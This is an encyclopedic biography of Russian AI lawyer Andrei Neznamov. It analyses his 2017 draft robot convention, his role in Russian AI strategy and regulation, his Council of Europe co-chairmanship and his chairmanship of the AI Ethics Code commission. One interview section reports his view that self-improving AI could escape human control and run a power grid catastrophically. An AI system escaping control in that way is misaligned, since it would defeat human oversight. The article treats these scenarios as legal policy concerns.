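# Andrei Neznamov: Russian legal scholar, Sber executive and chairman of the AI ethics commission

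## Legal training and the draft robot convention, to 2018

Andrei Vladimirovich Neznamov (often spelled Andrey) is a Russian lawyer who specialises in rules for robots and artificial intelligence. He works for Sber, Russia's largest bank and one of the country's leading developers of AI models. *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?* (Neznamov and Chache, 2025) lists him in its byline as a managing director there. Since 2022 he has chaired the commission that implements Russia's voluntary AI Ethics Code. He also co-wrote the national AI strategy of 2019 and the government's 2020 concept for regulating AI and robotics, according to ICT.Moscow's *Andrey Neznamov has been appointed chairman of the international group* (2020). His career is worth following mainly because he has helped write Russian AI policy while working for a company subject to it. He came to the subject from private practice,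 with a draft treaty in which he asked developers to treat AI as dangerous until proven otherwise.

By November 2017 Neznamov held the degree of candidate of law, a Russian research degree roughly comparable to a PhD. He used that title in Robopravo's *Information Bulletin of News and Publications on the Regulation of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the digest of a research centre he headed. The university where he trained and the subject of his dissertation are unconfirmed. He shares his surname and initials with Alexander Neznamov, who is identified in *Digital Technologies and Subjects of Civil Procedure* (2023) as a candidate of law and associate professor at the Ural State Law University in Yekaterinburg. In 2020 Alexander published an article on AI in the courts with an "An. V. Neznamov", evidently Andrei, so "A. V. Neznamov" in a catalogue can be either man.

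### Dentons, the Grishin bill and Robopravo

In 2017 Neznamov was working at Dentons, an international law firm with offices in Moscow and St Petersburg. His exact post and the dates he started and left are unconfirmed. Drafting rules for lightly regulated technologies had become something of a speciality for the firm. Its lawyers had already written proposals on the Internet of Things, 3D printing and virtual worlds, according to a press release from Dentons (2017).

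In December 2016 Dentons produced the concept of a robotics bill, which it described as Russia's first, for Grishin Robotics, a company belonging to Dmitry Grishin, a co-founder of the internet group Mail.Ru. Vladislav Arkhipov, a counsel at Dentons, and Viktor Naumov, a partner who ran the firm's Russian technology practice, wrote the bill. Neznamov was not an author. Arkhipov and Naumov published and explained the text in *Artificial intelligence and autonomous devices in legal context* (2017).

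Their main idea was to add a chapter on "robot-agents" to the Russian Civil Code. They defined a robot as a device that can act, choose its actions and assess the consequences from information about its surroundings, without full human control. Most robots would remain ordinary property. A manufacturer could choose to enter a model in a state register, and the owner of a robot of that model could then make it a robot-agent by publicly announcing that it had begun to work in that status. The robot would then have its own property, make contracts in its own name and answer for its debts with that property, much as a company does. Arkhipov and Naumov took the comparison from the theory that a company is a legal fiction, something that exists only because the law created it.

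Under the bill, if an owner gave a delivery robot 500,000 roubles (an invented figure) and it broke a contract and owed a customer 800,000, the owner would be liable only up to the 500,000. If the robot ran the customer over, and it counted as a "source of increased danger" under the Civil Code, whoever held it would be liable without that limit. In either case, the owner or holder could escape liability by proving that the cause lay with the developer, the manufacturer or the maintenance firm, which would then have to pay even if it was not at fault. The bill did not cover software that ran outside a physical device. The two authors offered the bill as a starting point for debate and said it was not ready for the legislature in that form.

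Robopravo came out of the debate that followed. Neznamov and Naumov set up the non-profit in early 2017. Its full name is the Research Center for Problems of Regulation of Robotics and AI, and "Robopravo" joins the Russian words for "robot" and "law". A representative of the centre told the business news outlet RBC that the Grishin amendments had prompted the convention on robots, but that the two texts hardly overlapped in meaning. The amendments had made people ask whether Russia needed robotics laws in general, beyond a change to one code. Robopravo reprinted RBC's report, dated 20 November 2017, in its bulletin.

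In September 2017, Dentons announced a cooperation agreement with Robopravo, a centre that two of the firm's own lawyers had founded. Dentons also supported the bulletin, and two of its employees helped to prepare it. The press release describes Robopravo as a "virtual platform" for experts who draft legislation and study foreign law, but it was probably more like a small circle of well-connected lawyers than a research institute with a staff.

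On 10 November 2017 Neznamov spoke about the legal side of robot safety at the Institute of State and Law of the Russian Academy of Sciences, where Naumov was a senior researcher. By December 2019 Neznamov was also a senior researcher there, in the sector for information law and international information security. He gives that post in the byline of Neznamov (2019), *Legal aspects of the implementation of the National strategy for the development of artificial intelligence until 2030*. The date he joined is unconfirmed.

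### The Model Convention

Neznamov and Naumov released version 1.0 of their *Model Convention on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* in November 2017. It has a preamble and 42 short articles, and is a treaty only in form, since no states had negotiated it. Under Article 38, a developer or manufacturer could declare that it was following all or some of the rules. The stated aims were to gather rules that various experts had proposed over the years, point out likely problems and start an international discussion. The two lawyers used "robot" in the widest sense, including cyber-physical systems (physical equipment controlled by software) with any kind of AI.

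The safety rules open with Article 6, which allows people to create and use robots only with the greatest possible safety for people, society and the state, and without harm to humans, other living beings or their environment. Almost any machine can hurt someone, so this principle gives little guidance on its own, and most of the guidance comes from the articles after it.

Article 7 prohibits creating robots that can deliberately harm a person on their own initiative, unless the convention provides otherwise. Under Article 8, an "intelligent robot" must not harm people or let them come to harm through inaction, except that it may cause harm that is forced and justified and helps prevent something worse. Whether something counts as harm depends on the information the robot had at the time. Most of this comes from science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, although Neznamov and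 Naumov warned in the preamble against assuming that developers would build those laws into every machine.

The exception in Article 8 is hard to apply. The draft names nobody to decide whether a harm was justified, and the exception would excuse a robot with poor sensors more often than one with good sensors. It is also unclear which machines the exception would cover, because Article 3 leaves the meaning of "intelligent robot" to common usage in each country or, failing that, to international standards.

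The two lawyers proposed stricter rules for robots that could kill or seriously injure someone. Article 13 gives medical robots, implants, highly automated vehicles and military robots as examples. Everyone involved must presume that such robots are dangerous, and the robots must have stronger protection than usual against unauthorised access. If a high-danger robot's design and purpose mean that it may adversely affect a person, Article 14 allows this only under the direct control of another human. Under Article 15, a softer rule for robots in general, people should be able to control them directly or indirectly, as far as this is possible and justified for the kind of robot.

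Some of the other rules are more like engineering requirements. Article 16 requires a robot to constantly record its operating conditions and all its actions in a "black box" that the authorities and the people responsible for the robot can consult. Article 17 requires any robot that physically interacts with people and is not under direct human control to have a "red button" for shutting it down at once or in an emergency. Under Article 25, anyone who deals with a robot must be made aware that it is a robot, unless the circumstances require otherwise or the robot's purpose makes this unnecessary.

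Four articles deal with AI itself, and the first two are probably the strictest in the text. Developers, researchers and funders may not disregard the opinion that AI could have irreversible consequences and carry existential risks to humanity (Article 30). They must also presume that any AI technology is dangerous to people until proven otherwise (Article 31). Neznamov and Naumov did not specify what proof would be enough or who would assess it. They also did not define AI, so the presumption would seem to cover a spam filter as well as a system that runs a power station. Under Article 32, nobody should interact with AI without being told of it and agreeing to it. Article 33 extends the rules on robots to cyber-physical systems with AI, taking into account how they are built.

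Articles 34 to 37 of the convention would restrict military robots but not ban them. Developers would have to build the limits of international humanitarian law into the robots from the start, in a form that nobody could change later. Armies could not use them to harm civilians, and would have to avoid or minimise harm to enemy soldiers by every means the circumstances allowed. If a robot committed a war crime, the rules on responsibility for war crimes committed by the people controlling it would apply. But if the robot picked its own targets, it may be hard to say who was controlling it. Article 14 would partly address this problem by requiring direct human control of robots on the high-danger list, which includes military robots.

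### A driverless car under the rules

Article 9, the rule of equal risk, is the easiest article to put into numbers. A person must not face a greater risk to life or health in an activity that involves robots than in the same activity without them. Suppose a city is deciding whether to allow driverless taxis and has the following injury rates, which are invented for illustration.

| Injuries per 100 million km | Human drivers | Driverless taxis |
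|---|---|---|
| People in the car | 6 | 2 |
| Pedestrians | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 7 |

Overall the taxis would be safer, with 7 injuries per 100 million kilometres instead of 10, but pedestrians would be worse off. The wording of Article 9 concerns the risk to a person, and on that reading the taxis fail. They would pass if the rule were about the total for a city, and nothing else in the convention settles which reading is right.

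It would also be difficult to gather evidence that such vehicles are safer than human drivers. At the human rate of 10 injuries per 100 million kilometres, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would average one injury in its first 10 million kilometres. If injuries occur independently, the fleet would still have about a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of causing none, so a clean record at that point would be very weak evidence of safety. That chance would fall to 5% only after about 30 million kilometres. Since Article 13 requires everyone to presume such vehicles dangerous, the operator would presumably have to collect this evidence.

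Even if the taxis pass on every reading, Article 14 could still keep them off the road. A car at speed may injure people, and highly automated vehicles are on the high-danger list, so a human would have to be in direct control and the car would no longer be driverless. It is difficult to defend a narrower reading, in which Article 14 covers only the effects that designers intend a machine to have on a body, such as a surgical cut or a gunshot. That reading would exempt taxis, which are meant to carry people and hurt them only by accident. But in Article 13 Neznamov and Naumov put automated vehicles among the robots that can do serious harm because of their "design and purpose", and they repeated that phrase almost exactly in Article 14.

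A remote operator would help only in part. Someone who steers one car from a control room is arguably in direct control of it, while someone who monitors twenty cars is not. Article 15 accepts indirect control, but it is the general rule, and lawyers normally let a special rule override a general one. The red button also poses problems. A taxi that stops dead in fast traffic because a passenger pressed it may cause a crash, and Article 17 does not specify who may demand the shutdown.

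Article 14 rules out a driverless car however safe it is, even one that easily meets the test in Article 9. Perhaps the two authors were thinking of scalpels and weapons when they drafted Article 14 and did not check it against their whole list.

### The interview on strong AI

Neznamov gave his reasons for the project in *We must not allow to destroy mankind*, a 2017 interview with the Russian online newspaper Realnoe Vremya. He saw a danger in "strong AI", meaning AI that could improve itself, far exceed human intelligence and escape control. He said that some experts believed it could be deadly, and that if the possibility was even 0.000001%, "lawyers must intervene".

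His figure of one chance in 100 million works as a very low threshold and was not offered as an estimate. About 7.5 billion people were alive in 2017, so a one-in-100-million chance that all of them die comes to 75 expected deaths, which might justify some rules but hardly sweeping ones. The argument carries more weight only if extinction is much worse than the sum of the deaths, for instance because it also prevents every later generation, but Neznamov did not discuss this. A threshold this low would also involve lawyers in nearly any powerful technology, and it gives no guidance on how strict they should be. In the same answer he said that laws must not hold back the development of technology, which suggests light regulation, but his own Article 31 is much stricter, since it presumes that all AI is dangerous.

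When Realnoe Vremya asked what a catastrophe might look like, Neznamov described an AI that runs a country's power grid and goes out of control. A malfunction would be enough to bring down the grid, he said, even if the AI had no wish to kill anyone. An AI with goals of its own could destroy a whole country. He took his global scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and from James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*. In it, an AI works day and night on better versions of itself, and its intelligence grows exponentially until it is millions of times smarter than humans and nobody can control it.

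These scenarios call for different precautions. The grid failure requires only an unreliable system in an important place, not strong AI, and engineers can reduce that risk with testing, backups and manual control. It is not clear that any of these would work against a machine far cleverer than its operators. The convention also fits the grid case imperfectly. Its red-button rule covers only robots that physically interact with people, which a grid controller does not do, so one would have to rely on the general duty of human control in Article 15 and the presumption of danger in Article 31.

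Neznamov had no such worries about the robots of his own day. He called them "an absolute boon" and said he sincerely believed technology would make the world better. The interviewer asked whether it also made people stupider and less happy and left them with fewer jobs. He answered that when robots could rescue people and reduce road casualties, the choice between those lives and abstract questions about the happiness of mankind was obvious to him. He said it might be time to think about such questions once robots did almost everything for us. This position is hard to reconcile with his Article 14, which, read literally, would keep a human at the controls of every automated car.

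He also said that very few people could judge how far each country had got with AI, because states and large corporations did not always develop it openly. Some company, he said, might already have made great progress in secret.

### The State Duma and the publications of 2018

The draft went to the State Duma (the lower house of the Russian parliament), the Foreign Ministry and Russia's representative at the United Nations, according to Realnoe Vremya. Neznamov did not expect the UN to accept it unchanged. The Duma's committee on economic policy, industry, innovation and entrepreneurship planned to look at it in the first half of 2018, together with proposals for robotics legislation. Its chairman, Sergei Zhigarev, confirmed the plan to RBC through an aide.

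Zhigarev sat on Robopravo's expert council and wrote the foreword to its November 2017 bulletin, in which he suggested that the convention could be a first step towards cooperation between countries. Because of these ties, his interest is weak evidence that the draft had wider support in parliament. No committee decision for or against the draft has come to light. Even a favourable decision would not have made it international law, because other states would also have had to sign up.

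In November 2017 Neznamov spoke on the subject at a robotics exhibition in Moscow and joined Naumov and Arkhipov on a panel in St Petersburg. He planned to present the convention at a social science conference in Paris at the end of December. Early in 2018 he and Naumov published "Strategy for regulation of robotics and cyber-physical systems" in that year's second issue of the Russian law journal *Zakon*.

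The Moscow publisher Infotropic Media published two books he edited in the same year. *Regulation of Robotics: An Introduction to "Robolaw"* covers legal aspects of robotics and AI, and Arkhipov was among its authors. *The New Laws of Robotics* surveys how countries around the world regulate the field. Neznamov wrote it with five co-authors, including Alexander Volynets of Dentons, who had helped with the Robopravo bulletin.

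Little else on the subject existed in Russian. In 2017 Arkhipov and Naumov complained that the country had no systematic research on the regulation of robotics. In 2019 Neznamov still found that Russian legal scholars had hardly studied the regulation of AI, and that most of what they published was either journalistic or limited to separate problems in particular branches of law. By then he was an executive director at Sberbank.

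## State AI policy, Sber and the Council of Europe, 2019 to 2021

Neznamov joined Sber on an unconfirmed date between September 2017, when he was still at Dentons, and December 2019. His first known post was executive director of the bank's competence centre for data processing for government agencies, the title he used to sign his 2019 article on the national AI strategy. According to a footnote, the article is his personal expert opinion and not Sberbank's position. ICT.Moscow listed him in almost the same post in November 2020. Council of Europe papers from 2020 and 2021 list him as executive director for AI regulation, so he probably handled regulation from inside the data unit.

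By 30 May 2022 Neznamov was managing director of Sberbank's AI Regulation Center, according to the AI Alliance's *A Commission on AI Ethics has been established in Russia*. He also headed the working group on regulation at the alliance, an association of Russian technology companies that includes Sber. The AI Alliance's *The new composition of the Commission* (2024), dated 26 July, lists him as managing director and head of Sberbank's Center for Human-Centered AI. The AI Alliance (2025) listed him as the centre's COO, and an undated page, *AI Ethics Advisory Council*, lists him as its director. He was still there on 28 November 2026, as managing director, according to the Orthodox news site Radonezh (2026). Whether the Center for Human-Centered AI replaced the AI Regulation Center is unconfirmed.

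Sber has published little about what these units do. Two employees of the Center for Human-Centered AI edited a white paper on AI ethics under Neznamov, and one of them was executive secretary of the ethics commission he chairs. In November 2026, Neznamov accompanied a deputy head of the bank to talks with the Russian Orthodox Church's bioethics commission about ethical and religious guidance for AI. These activities look more like policy and public relations than building models.

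### The National Strategy

President Vladimir Putin approved the National Strategy for the Development of AI to 2030 by decree on 10 October 2019. Neznamov wrote that he was a co-developer, and ICT.Moscow named him as a co-author a year later. These sources are hardly independent, since the ICT.Moscow news item was filed under Sberbank's name. Neither source identifies the parts he worked on. He wrote that the drafters had consulted a large number of experts, so he was probably one of many contributors.

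Most of the legal changes planned in the Strategy would help developers. The state would open up data, mostly anonymised, including data from government bodies and medical organisations, and would set special terms for using personal data in research and in building AI. It would also simplify testing, remove administrative barriers to exporting civilian AI products, develop common technical standards and encourage investment. Ethical rules for how people and AI interact come last on the list. The Strategy also warns that excessive regulation could considerably slow AI development.

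One plan was to let AI systems make some decisions themselves, including in government work. It excluded decisions that might infringe citizens' rights and lawful interests, and state functions that protect the safety of the population and the state. On this reading, software could approve a routine benefit claim, but a person would probably have to make any refusal. This would be hard to apply, because nobody knows whether a claim will be approved or refused until the system has processed it.

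Neznamov expected the Strategy's seven principles to shape later legislation. They cover human rights (including the right to work), safety, transparency, technological sovereignty, links between research and industry, thrift and competition. The safety principle prohibits using AI to cause deliberate harm and calls for preventing and minimising other bad consequences. None of the seven corresponds to Article 30 of his draft convention, which would have barred developers from disregarding the opinion that AI carries existential risks.

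Unlike the convention, the Strategy defined AI. It described AI as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions, including learning and finding solutions without a preset algorithm, and that achieves results in specific tasks at least comparable to those of human intellectual work. Read strictly, this would exclude systems that perform worse than a person, which may be the kind that most need rules. Neznamov stressed that the definition was meant only for the Strategy and not as a universal one. Ten months later the government reused it in the Concept. Russia updated the Strategy around February 2024, according to HSE University.

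### Three models of regulation

The 2019 article appeared in the law journal of Kutafin University in Moscow. The byline gives Andrei Neznamov's full name and his posts at Sber and Robopravo, so the article is certainly his and not Alexander Neznamov's. In it he sorted countries by how much weight they gave to planning documents, such as strategies, and how much to rules that bind people directly.

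| Model | What carries the weight | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| First | Planning documents, with very few binding rules | China, France |
| Second | Binding rules, usually for particular kinds of AI system | South Korea |
| Third, "hybrid" | A combination of both | United States, European Union |

He put Russia in the first model and found this understandable, because the country had almost no rules written specifically for AI. But any country that adopts a strategy before it passes laws will fall into that group, whether it plans to legislate heavily or not at all. The models may therefore reflect how far a country has got in regulating AI as much as the approach it has chosen. He also called the EU the ideal example of a comprehensive approach within the hybrid model, although the European Commission did not propose its AI regulation until April 2021.

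### The Concept of 2020

On 19 August 2020, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed the Concept for regulating AI and robotics until 2024 as government order 2129-r. It contains no list of authors, and ICT.Moscow's item is the only known source for Neznamov's part in it. The Concept set out the approach federal ministries were to take when drafting laws, but created no duties for companies. The ministries had three months to submit proposals for carrying it out.

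The priority was to stimulate the development and use of AI. The government would adopt restrictions only where AI carried an objectively high risk of harm, and officials would have to weigh the size and probability of the harm against the expected benefit. Where possible, companies would regulate themselves through standards and codes of ethics. Using AI was not supposed to be a reason for restrictions in itself. This approach was nearly the opposite of Article 31 of the Model Convention, which presumed every AI technology dangerous until proven otherwise.

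Other ideas from the convention appeared in weaker form. The government wanted, as a general rule, to limit systems that can deliberately harm a person on their own initiative, and to keep humans in control as far as the required autonomy allows. It also wanted ministries to work out whether potentially harmful consumer products needed a "red button" for emergencies and a "black box" that records how harm occurred, both of which the convention had made mandatory for many robots. These similarities are weak evidence for the claim that Neznamov was a co-author, because he and Naumov had collected many of their rules from other experts.

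The change is clearest for driverless cars, which Article 14 of the convention would have kept off the road. In the Concept, the government treated the lack of a procedure for admitting them as a barrier to remove. It wanted rules for test cars with a remote operator, or with a driver who sits in the passenger seat and takes no active part in driving, and it eventually wanted to allow permanent use outside experiments. Such cars can also pass the comparison of harm with benefit more easily than the convention's rule of equal risk, because a large overall gain in safety can outweigh a small added risk to pedestrians.

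The main tool for introducing new products was the "experimental legal regime", or regulatory sandbox, in which companies test a technology under temporarily relaxed rules. Medical software shows why the government wanted sandboxes. Developers did not know whether an app or chatbot counted as a medical device that they had to register. Registration was slow and did not suit programs that need regular updates. In a sandbox, developers could test such programs without following procedures unsuited to software, while state bodies kept enough control to ensure safety. If the experiment succeeded, legislators could write the necessary exceptions into ordinary law. The government wanted these regimes in as many industries as possible, open to all interested companies on equal terms.

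In the Concept, the government saw no need for radical changes to liability rules at the current level of technology, only gradual improvements. It wanted further work on who should answer for harm done by highly autonomous systems under civil, criminal and administrative law, and on whether to adjust the rules for liability without fault. Insurance or compensation funds could pay the victims. But insurers had no clear rules for AI, which made cover either unavailable or unreasonably expensive, and compulsory insurance would have to wait for technical standards and statistics for setting premiums. The victim of a faulty robot therefore still had no special rule to rely on in 2020, although the robotics bill of 2016 had proposed one.

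The government left other disputes open too, such as who should own works that AI produces without a person's creative contribution. It advised against adopting a single legal definition of AI for all industries.

Several of the plans would suit a bank that develops AI. In finance, sandboxes were to become the normal way of testing new services, and ministries were to add restrictions only after fully assessing their effects. The government would consider letting holders of professional secrets, including banking secrets, send data to outside firms for processing. It also wanted developers to take an active part in drafting the laws. Other companies also stood to gain, and nothing shows that Neznamov wrote any of these passages. If he was a co-author, he helped write plans that would ease the rules for his employer, Sber.

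### The Council of Europe consultation

The government also wanted Russians to help write international AI rules, above all at the OECD, the Council of Europe and the United Nations. Less than two months later, Neznamov was doing so at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU. Its Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) had been considering since 2019 whether Europe needed a legal framework for AI and what it might contain. The committee had three working groups, covering policy, legal frameworks, and consultations and outreach.

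The consultations group unanimously chose Neznamov and Victoria Alsina Burgués, a Spanish academic in New York, as co-chairs at its first meeting on 5 and 6 October 2020, according to the Council of Europe's *Rapport de la réunion* (2020). ICT.Moscow announced in November that Neznamov had become chairman, without the "co-". He represented Russia in the group, which had 13 member states and 10 participants and observers.

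The group had to decide whom CAHAI should consult, how and about what. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Progress Report* (2020), by December the group had identified more than 220 organisations and people to approach and more than 40 possible consultation methods. Neznamov helped with the list of whom to consult and warned against using too many methods because each added work. He also presented the group's draft documents to CAHAI's steering bureau, according to the Council of Europe (2020).

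The secretariat wanted the consultation to run from February to April 2021, so that CAHAI would have the results by early June. The co-chairs doubted that the group could finish its preparations in time and asked for an extra meeting. The secretariat replied that it had neither the money nor the staff, and that member states' ministers had fixed the deadlines, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2020). CAHAI launched the consultation, a public survey, on 30 March 2021, according to *The Council of Europe’s recommendation for a legal framework on AI*.

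It drew 260 replies, 49 of them from state bodies. About 90% (234) came from Europe, according to *AI policy, message delivered* (2021) by ECNL, a civil-society law centre. Since anyone interested could answer, the replies are better evidence of what organisations already following the subject wanted than of what Europeans in general thought.

Many of these organisations wanted more regulation than the Russian government had planned. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2021), the group noted strong support for binding rules, especially for high-risk uses, and concluded that self-regulation "appeared not to be sufficient". Respondents often wanted developers or operators to be required to show that a system does not harm people, which is quite close to Article 31 of Neznamov's own convention. They worried most about facial recognition and the scoring of individuals, although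 no clear majority supported or opposed a ban on facial recognition. In the Concept, by contrast, the Russian government had listed obstacles to video surveillance with biometric identification among the barriers it wanted to remove in cities.

At the June 2021 meeting on these results, Neznamov twice pointed out that they did not bind the Council of Europe. A co-chair might have said this whatever his own views, and in the minutes Neznamov does not argue against binding rules. By then, Alsina had left the group to become a minister in the Catalan government.

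In July, CAHAI told its two other working groups to take the results into account, according to the Council of Europe. Those two groups then drafted the possible elements of a legal framework, according to the final paper (Council of Europe, 2021). CAHAI adopted them at its last plenary, from 30 November to 2 December 2021. Neznamov therefore helped to organise the evidence for a future treaty but did not draft these elements.

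The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, ending Russia's part in the project before states negotiated the treaty. CAHAI had already finished its work, so the expulsion did not cut short Neznamov's term as co-chair.

### UNESCO

No source confirms that Neznamov helped draft UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, the non-binding text that its 193 member states adopted in November 2021. A group of 24 independent experts wrote the first version in 2020, and national delegations revised it in April and June 2021, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). Russia and Iran tried to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights, but the original wording stayed. Russia also objected that the section on monitoring put too much emphasis on evaluation, but no source links Neznamov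 to either position.

In December 2021 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russian experts had taken part in UNESCO's work on AI ethics. He singled out an ethics committee under Alexander Kuleshov (TASS, *Lavrov noted Russia's success in promoting AI ethics at UNESCO*). Neznamov's only documented link to this work came later, when he was listed as a speaker at a Moscow conference on implementing the UNESCO Recommendation (MGIMO, *National experience in implementation of the UNESCO Recommendation*, 2023).

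At that conference, Pankova (2023) reports, an official from the Russian president's office called Russia's AI Ethics Code an important contribution to the Recommendation. This is doubtful because Russian companies first signed the Code in October 2021, about four months after the delegations had approved most of the UNESCO text. Only earlier drafts of the Code could have influenced that text.

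## The AI Ethics Code and the commission he chairs, from 2021

The AI Ethics Code began in December 2020, when President Putin instructed Russia's AI community to write ethical rules for itself. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko recalled this at the signing ceremony, according to HSE University, whose experts helped with the text. The AI Alliance drafted the Code in 2021 with the Ministry of Economic Development and the Analytical Center, a research body attached to the government. Chernyshenko said about 500 experts took part. The business daily Kommersant (2021) reported that the National Strategy of 2019 had already provided for such a code.

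It is unconfirmed whether Neznamov helped draft the code. By May 2022 he headed the alliance's working group on regulation, which would be the natural group to do such work, but HSE University's account does not mention him. Sber itself was clearly involved, and Kommersant described it as the corporation "responsible" for developing AI.

The first companies and universities signed the code in late October 2021, at a forum on AI ethics. They included Sber, Yandex, the telecoms company MTS, the oil company Gazprom Neft, the state nuclear corporation Rosatom and several leading technical universities. According to Kommersant, the only Russian companies with their own AI ethics rules until then were Sberbank, Yandex and the software firm ABBYY. Eight more organisations signed in November at AI Journey, Sber's annual conference. Chernyshenko hoped for up to 100 more by the end of the year, but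 at the end of May 2022 the AI Alliance reported only "more than four dozen" signatories.

### What the signatories agree to

The AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code* is about a dozen pages long, and its obligations vary in strength. Signatories "must" obey existing law and use AI systems for their intended purpose, and they "should" do many other things. They are only "encouraged" to do several of the things an outsider would most want from them, such as assessing risks and telling people when they are dealing with a machine.

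The code's basic principle is a human-centered approach, in which human rights and freedoms are the greatest value in AI development and the main test of whether a developer behaves ethically. Under the same clause, developers should respect spiritual values and the traditions of peoples. Under the rule on autonomy, they should protect people's free will and right to choose, forecast any damage to human cognitive abilities early on, and not build systems that cause such damage on purpose. An app that unintentionally weakened pupils' arithmetic would probably not break this rule if its developers had tried to foresee the problem.

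The rule on discrimination has a larger gap, because developers need only verify that their algorithms and data do not entail "intentional" discrimination. At the October forum Alexander Krainov, who directs AI development at Yandex, said that the cause is often the training data rather than a developer's prejudice. A phone number or a name can end up in the data and reveal a person's nationality, and the model adapts to it. If a bank's credit model learned in this way to turn down people with foreign names, without anyone intending it, the bank would fall only under a weaker provision that encourages companies to use methods that detect discrimination. The Code also makes an exception for companies that openly declare that they sort users by such factors, so a bank could announce that it treats customers differently by age or social status, and this would not count as discrimination.

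The Code encourages signatories to assess the risks of their systems to individuals, society and the state, and to monitor them over the long term. For critical uses, it recommends bringing in a neutral third party or an official body, unless this would harm the system's performance, its security or the developer's trade secrets. Ruslan Ibragimov of HSE University, who took part in the drafting, said that the Code "prescribes the need for an independent assessment". This overstates the provision, which is a recommendation that covers only critical uses and has several exceptions.

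Human responsibility is the firmest of the Code's main rules. Developers should not let an AI system make moral choices, and a person or company must always be responsible for what the system does. Chernyshenko cited this rule in a lecture in September 2026, according to RT. The Code also calls for people to supervise every AI system and be able to cancel its socially or legally significant decisions, "where it is reasonably applicable".

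Clause 2.9 retains a little of Neznamov's earlier worry about strong AI. Its heading refers to control of "recursive self-improvement", but the text sets no limit on it. The clause encourages signatories to share information about how "general" AI might come about and to prevent possible threats, and it puts the use of such systems under state control. This is much milder than the presumption of danger in his draft convention.

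Joining the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code* is voluntary, and the Code's website describes it as "nonbinding". The Code applies only to AI systems "used exclusively for civil (nonmilitary) purposes". Read literally, this would exclude an image-recognition model that serves both supermarkets and military drones, although its civilian customers might expect the rules to protect them.

### How the Commission works

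The signatories run the Code through the Commission for the Implementation of the AI Ethics Code. An organisation applies to the alliance on paper or online. Under the Commission's undated regulations, it becomes a signatory once the Commission approves it. The Commission may discuss a doubtful candidate further, but the regulations do not require anyone to inspect the applicant's AI systems before approval.

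Each signatory then appoints an ethics officer, who is supposed to put the Code into practice inside the organisation. The officer also represents the organisation at a general assembly, which the Commission may call at least once a year. The assembled officers elect the Commission's members and chairman for two years, with no limit on re-election. Only representatives of signatories can be members, but outsiders can attend as non-voting observers. The seats are supposed to be balanced between companies on one side and scientific and civic organisations on the other.

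The Commission meets at least once a quarter and decides by simple majority, with half its members as a quorum. In a commission of 21, eleven members could hold a vote and six of them could decide it. The chairman approves the decision, though the regulations do not cover what happens if he refuses. He also sets the agenda, decides which questions go to a vote by correspondence and signs documents for the Commission. The AI Alliance serves as the secretariat.

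Three working groups do much of the Commission's detailed work. One develops a method for assessing the risks and human impact of AI systems, and another collects good ways of handling ethical problems. The third writes the criteria for judging whether signatories comply with the Code and evaluates how well it is working. Neznamov is listed as a member of all three. The Commission later added groups on medicine, education, justice and journalism.

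If a woman believed that a signatory's credit model had turned her down because of her name, she could complain to the Commission through its website, where it promises a review and a reply. The Commission could ask the lender for information, which the lender's ethics officer would have to provide unless it was confidential. If the officer kept refusing without good reason, the only penalty would be a letter asking the lender to appoint someone else. If the Commission found a violation, it could propose the lender's expulsion to a Supervisory Board, which includes officials, businesses, experts and religious representatives. An expelled lender would be removed from the public register of signatories, but it would not have to pay a fine, compensate the woman or change its model. She would have to rely on ordinary law for any of that.

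If the lender were Sber, the chairman would be one of its managing directors, and nothing in the regulations would require him to step aside. A member automatically loses his seat when his organisation leaves the register, so expelling Sber would end Neznamov's chairmanship.

The Commission would not take up a complaint about a government agency, because it does not consider how the Code works in executive bodies, parliament, the courts, inspectorates or the Bank of Russia. If the police misused a signatory's face-recognition software, the Commission could perhaps question the developer but not the police. Yet Pankova reports that in October 2023 Sergei Nakvasin, then director of the government's national AI centre, said more than 40 federal executive bodies had confirmed their commitment to ethical AI principles. He said the government checks this itself, through indexes and ratings.

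### Chairman since 2022

The ethics officers elected Neznamov chairman on 30 May 2022. Of the nine other members, one came from Yandex, one from MTS, and seven from universities, the Skolkovo innovation foundation and a policy research foundation. Companies therefore held three of the ten seats, including his, which gave some protection against the large developers outvoting everyone else. But every voting member belonged to an organisation that had signed the Code, and no member represented people whom AI systems might harm.

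On 26 July 2024 the alliance announced that the officers had re-elected Neznamov. The new members included Vladislav Arkhipov, apparently the lawyer who co-wrote the Grishin robotics bill of 2016. Neznamov reported on the Commission's first two years. According to the AI Alliance, the Commission had held more than 20 signing rounds in that time and brought the Code to more than 380 participants from 21 jurisdictions. Working groups had also published recommendations on ethical problems.

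He also listed two declarations that leading companies had written and signed to follow up the Code, one on the responsible export of AI technologies and one on responsible generative AI. The alliance's announcement gives their titles but not their terms. A headline on the Commission's website reads "AI Alliance members push for easier exports of AI technology", so the companies may have wanted easier access to foreign markets as well as restraint in selling to them.

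The number of signatories has kept growing since then.

| Date | Signatories | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | About 30 | AI Alliance |
| May 2022 | More than four dozen | AI Alliance |
| October 2023 | More than 250 (19 of them foreign) | Pankova |
| July 2024 | More than 380 | AI Alliance |
| Undated | More than 900 | AI Alliance |
| Undated, most recent | 1,294 | AI Alliance |

Much of this growth came at one international technology congress, apparently later in 2024, where 423 organisations signed at once and roughly doubled the total. The Commission seems unlikely to have looked closely at each of them.

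All of these figures count activity. A company can sign the Code without changing its conduct, whether because it ignores the Code or because it already behaved well. Better evidence would be the number of systems that signatories altered or withdrew after a risk assessment, or the number of complaints that the Commission upheld. The results that Neznamov gave in 2024, as the alliance reported them, include no evidence of this kind. The Commission could include it in the annual report that the regulations require it to give the Supervisory Board on how signatories are applying the Code.

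### The White Paper

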